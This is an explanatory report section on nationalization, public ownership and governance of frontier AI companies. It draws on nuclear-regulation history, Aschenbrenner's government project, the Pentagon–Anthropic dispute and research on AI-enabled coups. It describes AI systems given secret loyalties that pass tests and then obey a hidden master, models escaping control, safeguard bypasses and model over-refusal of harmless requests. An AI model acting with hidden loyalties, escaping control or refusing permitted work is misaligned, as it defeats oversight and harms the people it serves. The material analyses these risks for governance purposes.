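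Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published comment. They disagree about whether competition made reactors safer, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

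Hausman's results don't test state ownership, because the "public utilities" that sold the reactors were mostly private companies that served the public at regulated prices. The results cast doubt on the idea that more exposure to profit means less safety, but they don't show that a government would have run the reactors worse. The best-known accidents don't settle that question either. Three Mile Island, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, was privately owned, but the federally owned TVA ran the Browns Ferry plant, where a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle started a fire, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

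The evidence from other industries is similar. Bier, Joosten and colleagues studied deregulation in American railroads and aviation and in British electricity for the NRC. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, they found no widespread safety lapses, and rail and air safety improved over the long term. However, the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where Bier worked, noted that the railroads and the British electricity industry cut so many jobs that people worried about worker fatigue.

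Outside scrutiny may matter more than the type of owner. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events later, even with many statistical controls. Longer reviews may not have caused the difference, but we would expect it if regulators caught problems before the reactors started. Hausman also thinks the improvement she found depended on a strong regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant.

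### The Atomic Energy Commission

For two decades, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Congress created the agency in 1946 and gave it both jobs in a 1954 law. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. The AEC also built and tested nuclear weapons. An official NRC history says the agency devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and the promotion of nuclear power.

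The AEC's handling of its accident research shows how these jobs conflicted. An early study for the agency estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts put the odds at about one in a million per reactor each year, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that critics of nuclear power seized on the study and that refuting it became a priority. In 1964 the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy asked the AEC for an update, but the new estimates were even worse because reactors had become larger.

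The Atomic Energy Commission first tried to separate regulation from promotion within the agency. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, and two years later it moved them to offices in a different Maryland suburb. But the director still reported to the same commissioners who were promoting nuclear power. Critics continued to call the arrangement a conflict of interest, and in October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that broke up the agency. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over research and development.

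Private companies owned most of the commercial reactors that the AEC regulated, so the agency's bias came from its mission to make the industry grow. A government could have that mission without owning any of the companies. Ownership would add a financial reason for the same bias.

### Hanford

The US government owned the country's nuclear weapons sites and regulated their safety itself. Hanford, in Washington State, made nearly two-thirds of the country's weapons-grade plutonium, according to the Arms Control Association. From 1944 to 1957, it released nearly 1 million curies of radioactive iodine into the air. The accident at Three Mile Island released 15 to 24 curies, and the authorities there impounded milk from nearby dairies, as The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission* notes.

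One of Hanford's releases was deliberate. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials wanted a way to monitor Soviet plutonium production from a distance. That December, the AEC and the Air Force conducted an experiment called the Green Run, which the National Park Service's *The Green Run* describes as Hanford's largest single release of iodine-131. Workers normally let spent fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that most of the iodine-131 would decay. They dissolved this fuel after 16 days, according to ACHRE, a federal committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so this fuel contained roughly 600 times as much of it as fuel cooled for 90 days. The Air Force also had the plant's filters turned off.

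People living downwind didn't learn about the Green Run for 37 years. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies* describes how Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter in Spokane, began writing in 1984 about illness among nearby farm families. Under growing public pressure, the Department of Energy declassified thousands of pages of records in 1986. Voters can punish a government for running a dangerous plant only if they know about the danger, and the same would be true of a secret government AI project.

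Hanford is imperfect evidence of how an operator behaves without a profit motive, because DuPont and later General Electric ran the site under contract, and much of the pressure to compromise on safety came from the arms race. But the government set the production goals, ordered the Green Run and decided what to keep secret. Public ownership gave it no reason to slow down once it believed it was racing the Soviet Union.

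The arrangement outlasted the Cold War. In 1993 the Department of Energy committed to outside regulation of worker safety, and it later announced that it would phase out self-regulation over ten years. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Department of Energy* (1998) that the department's position had become unclear. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found that the department was still responsible for regulating its more than 200 high-hazard nuclear facilities. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce highlighted GAO's finding that at least 31 facilities had operated for long periods without meeting nuclear safety requirements. The defense sites do have an independent safety board, but its role is to provide advice and recommendations, as Conway, Eggenberger and colleagues told Congress in *External Safety Regulation of Department of Energy Defense Nuclear Facilities* (2000).

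### How much of this applies to AI?

The political part of the comparison probably applies more strongly to AI. An inspector can show that a water utility exceeded a numerical limit, but regulators have no agreed limit for how capable or unpredictable an AI model may be. A regulator who wanted to stop a state-owned laboratory from releasing a model would first have to win an argument about whether the model was dangerous, against officials who knew more about it and had a stake in its success.

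Hausman's reassuring result about profit is harder to apply to AI. An unsafe reactor often has to shut down, which costs its owner money immediately. An unsafe AI model can keep earning money until something goes wrong, and the harm may fall mostly on people who never paid for it. Safety testing also delays a model's release, so in the short run a developer earns more by doing less of it. Hausman warned that her findings might not hold for a plant near permanent closure, whose owner has little future income to protect. An AI company running out of cash could be in a similar position. Removing the profit motive might therefore do more good in AI than it would have in nuclear power, provided the new owner isn't just as impatient.

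None of these studies measures the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman had to assume that reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster. That is plausible for reactors, because engineers understand how a small failure can grow into a large one. It is less certain for AI, because a model could behave well for months and then fail in a way nobody had tested for. The closest parallel is the AEC in the 1950s. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) describes how regulators there wrote rules for a new and dangerous technology amid conflicting views. Changing who owned the reactors would not have helped them estimate how likely an accident was.

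### A fund without a vote

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes passive public ownership to prevent a conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them. A separate public wealth fund would hold the government's shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI could control it. The fund would have few or no votes, and would either stay off company boards or appoint independent directors with a narrow financial mandate. Safety rules would come from general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts. The companies would get no exemption from liability or antitrust law and no promise of a bailout.

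The firewall would make it harder for a president to use the government's shares to influence what a chatbot says. It would also give up nearly everything the Sanders commission could do about safety, such as blocking a new data center or voting out a reckless director. The public would get a share of the profits but depend entirely on regulators for protection. That would be reasonable in an industry with a strong regulator and clear standards, but frontier AI doesn't yet have settled standards to enforce. The firewall also wouldn't apply to Congress, which would still write the safety laws and benefit from the fund's income.

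Kalash suggests that, in return for public computing power, energy or contracts, the government could require companies to support safety testing and to place their safety documentation with a third party. This is Kalash's most useful idea for safety, and it doesn't depend on the public owning shares. It would give outsiders some of the information that Hanford's neighbors lacked.

Congress could instead let the fund vote and give a separate agency the power to stop any developer, including a publicly owned one. The NRC has this power over the TVA's reactors. The agency would still need protection from Congress, which could exempt a public AI company as easily as it exempted the Tellico Dam.

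## How does a security-state takeover differ from democratic public ownership?

A government might also take control of AI companies because it regards advanced AI as a weapon. Supporters of this kind of takeover want to keep the technology away from China and put it under a reliable chain of command. A government can do both without owning any shares in the companies.

### The government project

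Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security case for government control of AI in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

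Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about theft. A spy who copies the file containing a model's trained parameters, or weights, has the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could protect its weights from a full-scale Chinese espionage effort. A government could vet researchers, monitor them and guard the data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) repeated the warning, claiming that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. It also noted that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

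Aschenbrenner also fears the companies' own leaders. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and wouldn't need his employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner would rather trust the courts, Congress and military officers who refuse illegal orders, since these have restrained the US government for centuries.

He argues that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay because their test results look ambiguous, just as they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He admits he isn't confident the government would handle this well. A project created to beat China would be under great pressure to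 skip the delay.

The companies could remain private under this plan. Aschenbrenner compares them to Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which work closely with the Pentagon, and he expects the AI companies to sell civilian products once the danger has passed. His project would change who makes the decisions but might not change who owns the companies or receives the profits.

The political part of the forecast hasn't come true so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 2026 most of the technical predictions he checked were holding up, but there had been no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coalition of democracies. Some of the deadlines are in 2028 or later.

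### Confiscation from the left

In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for a takeover in language close to Aschenbrenner's. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman doesn't know whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, but thinks the public should take the industry from them either way.

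Aschenbrenner wants to strengthen the AI industry's growing ties with what Ackerman calls the "Security State", but Ackerman objects to those ties. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* reported that the Pentagon had already awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead argues for nationalization because the public contributed to AI, a reason that would apply even if AI had no military use.

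Ackerman wants to pay the current owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says the Defense Production Act could be the "lever" for a takeover. That 1950 law lets the president order companies to accept defense contracts and fill them first. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, but can't use the act to take ownership of a company. The act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

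Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* made the same point about Sanders's stock tax. The law Ackerman chose, the Defense Production Act, also gives its powers to the president, so using it in 2026 would have strengthened Trump's control over AI without giving the public any new way to control him.

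### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how much pressure a government can put on an AI company it doesn't own. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion on the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided in January 2026 that the Pentagon's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

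Hegseth had warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. The government had used the act on AI companies before, but only to get information. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Hegseth might have been able to use it to demand priority access to Claude. It is less clear that he could have made Anthropic train a version without its usual limits, because the company would have had to create a product it didn't sell.

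Instead, on March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work. Calling Claude too dangerous to use was nearly the opposite of his earlier threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was too important for Anthropic to withhold. The label also threatened much more than one contract, since it would have forced companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut their business ties with Anthropic, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026).

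The Pentagon had a democratic argument, since an elected president had appointed Hegseth and nobody had elected Anthropic's executives. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, complained that the company wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law doesn't yet cover what the technology can do, and the officials who want to use a model are usually the first to decide whether a use is lawful.

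Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it couldn't tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

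On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2 to 1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the majority resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because the case involved national security. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It also ruled that the government didn't have to show hostile intent.

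That ruling could discourage companies from making their models safer. Part of the evidence against Anthropic was that Claude had refused some requests from government researchers. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm, and the models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use this law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

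The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. A Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026) thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

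### Soft nationalization

In soft nationalization, a government gains control over private AI companies through contracts, security rules, reviews or small ownership stakes. The Cairo Review describes this as "already underway" and predicts that it will proceed in stages. The government would first demand information about new models, then set conditions on their release, and then bring the companies into its military and intelligence work. It would consider seizing a company only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred.

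In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to their models before release. The order rejected licensing, so a company could legally release a model without the government's approval. But The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access and regular consultation.

Soon afterward, the government also intervened after a model had been released. It told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed users could bypass the model's safeguards. Public reports suggest Amazon's cloud business had alerted the officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited. The restriction was temporary, but nobody could say exactly which agency had the authority to decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

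These steps have mixed effects on catastrophic risk. Early access could let government experts find a dangerous capability before criminals do. But the Cairo Review argues that if officials restrict models without explaining why, foreign customers may consider them unreliable and switch to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't withdraw. Those models also have safeguards that are easier to remove.

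The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". An intelligence chief can see information about foreign threats that an ordinary regulator can't, but his agencies also use AI and usually work in secret. Under the accord, the public has no vote and no right to see what the auditors find.

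Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this was very likely.

### One project or several?

Aschenbrenner assumes that merging the companies would make AI safer. Davidson and Hadshar, of the think tank Forethought, tested that assumption in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They compared one project, created by merging the developers or closing all but the leader, with several competing ones.

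A merger would probably reduce racing among American companies. Davidson and Hadshar doubt the benefit would be large, because regulation could also reduce racing and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry can even improve safety when companies look for flaws in each other's models or publish safety research to appear more responsible.

They find it unclear how a merger would affect the race with China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling every company's chips would extend the lead to a year. The project could pause for six months to work on safety and still be six months ahead. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and won back those six months, the same pause would leave the United States with no lead. A merger might also add bureaucracy that slows American progress, or make a pause politically harder because the government had justified the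 project as a way to beat China.

The effect on information security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security experts, but it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, than China. Stopping weaker thieves would still reduce proliferation. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could also protect several separate companies, but some readers objected that a thief needs to break into only the least secure one.

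Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct or sell the public an equally good model. It would also work more closely with the White House, since there is only one president to oversee it. They suggest that the project could share its models with many private companies, but they note that its leaders could later reverse that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good models to survive.

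Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, although they call the question very uncertain. Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10 percent, and they hadn't modeled how to weigh that risk against the risk of dictatorship. Someone who thinks AI takeover is much more likely could accept the rest of their analysis and still favor a merger, because which humans control AI matters less if humans are likely to lose control of it.

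One reply to the essay compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where a single bad ball could be disastrous. If each project had a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous system, and the chances were independent, five projects would have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one. Racing would increase the danger from each project. But the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because the companies use similar methods. If they all had the same flaw, five projects would be barely riskier than one.

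Davidson replied that one responsible project might protect everyone by finding a reliable safety method and sharing it. If each project had a 40 percent chance of finding one, again independently, five projects would have a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeded. This helps only if the successful project shares its method and the others adopt it before someone builds a dangerous system. Davidson thinks that at today's capabilities, one good project can do more good than one bad project does harm, but that this could reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world.

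### Who could seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI could let a very small group take over a country. A coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and many of them can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the head of government, that leader would no longer need the soldiers and officials to cooperate.

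The people who build the systems could also give them a secret loyalty. An autonomous weapon might pass every military test and later obey the developer or official who had planned this. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use their advantage in hacking, persuasion and planning until nobody could stop them. A single project would make both schemes easier, because it would have fewer independent experts who could detect a secret loyalty and no competitor with equally capable models.

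Aschenbrenner's case for trusting the government relies on officers refusing illegal orders, and the possibility that AI could replace those officers weakens it. His warning about chief executives still holds, since they could attempt many of the same schemes. But a president with a single national project would start with control of both the military and the best AI.

Anthropic defended limits on the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Such weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on protesters, and mass surveillance could help a leader find opponents before they organize. A company's terms of service give weak protection against either use, because the Pentagon can buy from a company with looser terms. This competition also lets a company refuse without depriving the military of AI.

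Secrecy would make an attempted coup harder to notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI. A small group of insiders would have to judge whether the system was safe, without help from most of the world's experts. They could easily talk themselves into continuing, especially if they believed that a rival was close behind.

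Kokotajlo's argument conflicts with Aschenbrenner's less than it first appears. A thief wants the weights and the training methods. Outside experts mostly need test results, an account of the goals developers tried to give the system, and a list of who can give it orders. A project could publish much of what the experts need while protecting the weights and training methods. Some test results, such as instructions for making a weapon, would still have to stay secret.

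Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting a central project to the initial training and safety testing of models. Private companies would adapt and sell the models, so the project would never control all their uses. The law could also forbid the project to pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds audits for secret loyalties and recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if the industry were fully merged. Aschenbrenner proposes that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, partly because Congress as a whole didn't know about the Manhattan Project.

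All these safeguards need someone to enforce them. Davidson and Hadshar haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a powerful central project from ignoring its own limits.

### Could one kind of takeover become the other?

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian critique of the Sanders bill, argues that there is little difference between the two kinds of takeover. The right talks about national security and the left about democracy, it says, but both give Washington "shares, seats, vetoes, and a cut of the upside". As written, though, the plans differ in ways that affect safety.

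| | Security project | Democratic public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | The president, defense officials and a project director | Commissioners, a public board or Congress, depending on the plan |
| Secrecy | Most work is classified | Votes and safety findings are public, but weights may stay secret |
| Permitted uses | Military needs come first and civilian products later | The law sets public goals and can prohibit some military uses |
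| Outside scrutiny | Congressional committees and inspectors with security clearances | Congress, courts, regulators, journalists and outside researchers |
| Removal of leaders | The president can dismiss them, often without public explanation | Elected officials can dismiss them under published rules |

The second column describes what supporters of public ownership want, and the plans don't fully deliver it. For example, the Sanders bill doesn't prohibit any military use of AI.

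An election could move a publicly owned developer from democratic control to control by the security state. Schneier and Sanders want Congress to oversee the laboratories they would create from failed AI companies. But a new president could appoint a director who preferred military work, classify the most capable models and stop publishing test results. The president could do this without a new law unless the one that created the laboratories forbade it. Sanders's fund would be harder to convert, because its commissioners would serve fixed terms and private investors would still own half of each company.

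As a private company, Anthropic could resist the government in a way that a federal laboratory could not. It refused Hegseth's terms, sued the government and won one of its two cases. The director of a federal laboratory who was ordered to accept the same terms would normally have to obey or resign. The laboratory's employees could leak information or quit, but the government would keep the models.

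An emergency could produce the same change faster. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's account of the Anthropic ruling, says the appeals court excused the government's hurried procedure partly because the Iran War began within days of the dispute. A court might be similarly lenient if a president took over a public laboratory during a war. The Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, but it took part in the Green Run within months of the first Soviet bomb test.

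Congress could make this kind of conversion harder. It could list prohibited uses in the law instead of relying on a general promise to serve the public, and require its own vote before the military took control of a laboratory. It could also keep the laboratories under separate directors with overlapping terms, so that a president couldn't replace them all at once. Keeping the laboratories separate would preserve some of the competition that Davidson and Hadshar value, but it would give up some of the safety benefit of public ownership, because the laboratories could start racing each other again.

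## Could public boards or citizens' assemblies govern an AI company?

A government could leave AI companies in private hands and still change who makes their decisions. It could require publicly chosen directors, or ask residents chosen by lot to set the rules. Founders could also put a company's controlling votes into a trust. None of these steps would give the public any of the profits.

Their effect on catastrophic risk depends on what the new decision-makers can do. They need at least four things:

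- Access to internal test results, including the ones managers would rather not share.
- Technical staff who don't answer to the managers and can tell whether a test was any good.
- Authority to stop a training run as well as a release, because a thief can steal a model, or a model can escape its controls, before any customer uses it.
- Protection from dismissal by the managers and investors whose plans they block.

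### A public majority

In June 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official running for the US Senate in Michigan, published an AI plan called *First, Do No Harm*. It would require every frontier developer to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public interest along with profit. The public would appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors, which means four on a seven-member board like Anthropic's.

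El-Sayed also supports the Sanders bill, and his campaign says his plan takes that bill "one step further" (Abdul for Senate's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026)). The extra step matters for safety because a public majority, unlike the evenly split board that Sanders's fund might get, could replace the chief executive or stop a training run.

The plan doesn't say who would appoint the public directors. If the president appointed them, Donald Trump could have chosen a majority of the board at every frontier company in 2026. Anthropic would probably not have refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, because his appointees would have controlled its board. Elections would avoid this problem, but few voters would know the candidates, and the companies would have a strong incentive to fund campaigns. The Senate primary that El-Sayed won drew nearly $60 million in outside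 spending, according to AP's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race*. Investors in a trillion-dollar company might spend far more on an election whose winner could delay its next model.

El-Sayed's precedents are weaker than he suggests. Norway influences Equinor's board because it owns most of the company, so Equinor is a precedent for public ownership. State utility commissions can veto major decisions, but they are regulators outside the company. The closest precedent is the Federal Reserve's regional banks, where the Fed's national board appoints three of each bank's nine directors to represent the public and commercial banks elect the other six.

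Other parts of the plan would help with safety regardless of who sat on the boards. An independent agency, like the one that approves new drugs, would test models before release, and AI used to build other AI would face the same review. These rules would cover every frontier developer in the country, so no American company could get ahead by avoiding them, though foreign developers still could. To address this, El-Sayed proposes a binding treaty with authority to pause dangerous development.

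El-Sayed won the general election in November and will take his seat in January 2027. His plan is still a campaign platform, and Trump could veto any bill based on it.

### OpenAI's board

When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, they had most of the formal power that El-Sayed wants for the public. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff pressed the board to reverse its decision. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

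The staff had the most leverage. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The firing had also put at risk their equity in a company worth over $80 billion. The directors could legally have held out, but almost all the researchers would have left and continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

The directors also had poor information. Helen Toner, one of the two who resigned, later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The board told employees very little about why it had fired him, which made it harder to win them over.

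The episode was an imperfect test of a safety decision, because a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety. Employees might react differently to evidence that a model was dangerous. A law that put public directors on the board of every frontier developer would also make quitting less effective, since the next employer would have them too. El-Sayed's proposal to make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up controlling interests in AI developers would help less, because Microsoft didn't need a controlling interest to put pressure on OpenAI.

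When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the equity and the power to appoint and remove directors. After negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company agreed that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. A safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's usual risk thresholds would allow it.

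These powers are clearer than the ones the board had in 2023. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the nonprofit provides little independent scrutiny. And OpenAI's value had grown about tenfold by March 2026, so its investors and employees would have much more to lose from a long delay.

### Purpose trusts

In August 2026 Jacobin proposed purpose trusts for AI, which would hold property for a stated aim instead of for named people. The family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all the company's voting shares into such a trust in 2022 to protect its environmental mission. Jacobin doubts that a large government stake would produce the results socialists want, given how much political power the very rich have. Trustees wouldn't have to put profit first, and a new president couldn't simply replace them all.

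A good purpose doesn't necessarily make a developer careful. A trust dedicated to curing disease could have as strong a reason to rush as any investor, and frontier developers owned by different trusts could race each other. A purpose trust is also hard to enforce because it has no beneficiaries, who in an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them, so someone else needs the right to sue. Unless the people AI affects have that right or help choose the trustees, a purpose trust takes control away from investors without giving it to the public.

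### Anthropic's Trust after the share sale

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that already has power over a frontier developer. Its trustees hold special shares that let them elect directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic says it designed the Trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors without any outside vote, and recently added Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair.

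Anthropic began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Neither the founders' share nor the Trust's shares carry any right to profits, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

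The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first left control with the Trust. The founders' share has no expiry date. If the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the other shareholders.

The Trust can't fire the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to act through its directors, and it chooses only four of the board's seven. In early October one of those four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, able to break a tie. He couldn't use that vote where he had a conflict of interest, presumably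 including his own dismissal, but he could have used it to approve a new model.

The founders may also be able to get around the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that they can overrule it with the employees' support. Anthropic's employees could help defeat the Trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to quit. Employee votes could be a useful check on trustees who behaved badly, but many employees own stock and would lose money if the Trust blocked a profitable model.

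Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI safety researcher.

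Anthropic's spending commitments would make a long pause expensive. The company has agreed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. At that rate, it would owe about $35 billion during a six-month pause, whether or not it had a new model to sell.

Anthropic could afford that. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put its expected proceeds from the sale at another $79 billion. Amodei promised that day to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and said the money strengthened the company's resolve. That is plausible for a pause of months, but a pause of several years would be much harder because more than $800 billion of the commitments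 fall due later.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives the decision to people with no special stake in the company. Organisers usually invite residents at random, then choose members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Members hear from and question experts, discuss what they've learned and agree on conclusions.

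Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people, Agence Europe (2024) reported. The panel met over three weekends and produced nine key messages. One was that AI should help workers and not replace them, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). The members also worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and Press Club Brussels noted that EU policy didn't do enough to address these concerns.

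The panel had no power to make anyone act on its conclusions. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by one of the organisers, says members produced a vision of what is desirable in AI instead of a list of recommendations. They presented it to politicians and companies on May 25. This was too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because EU governments had given it final approval four days earlier. A vice-president of the European Commission congratulated the members and hoped other countries would follow Belgium's example.

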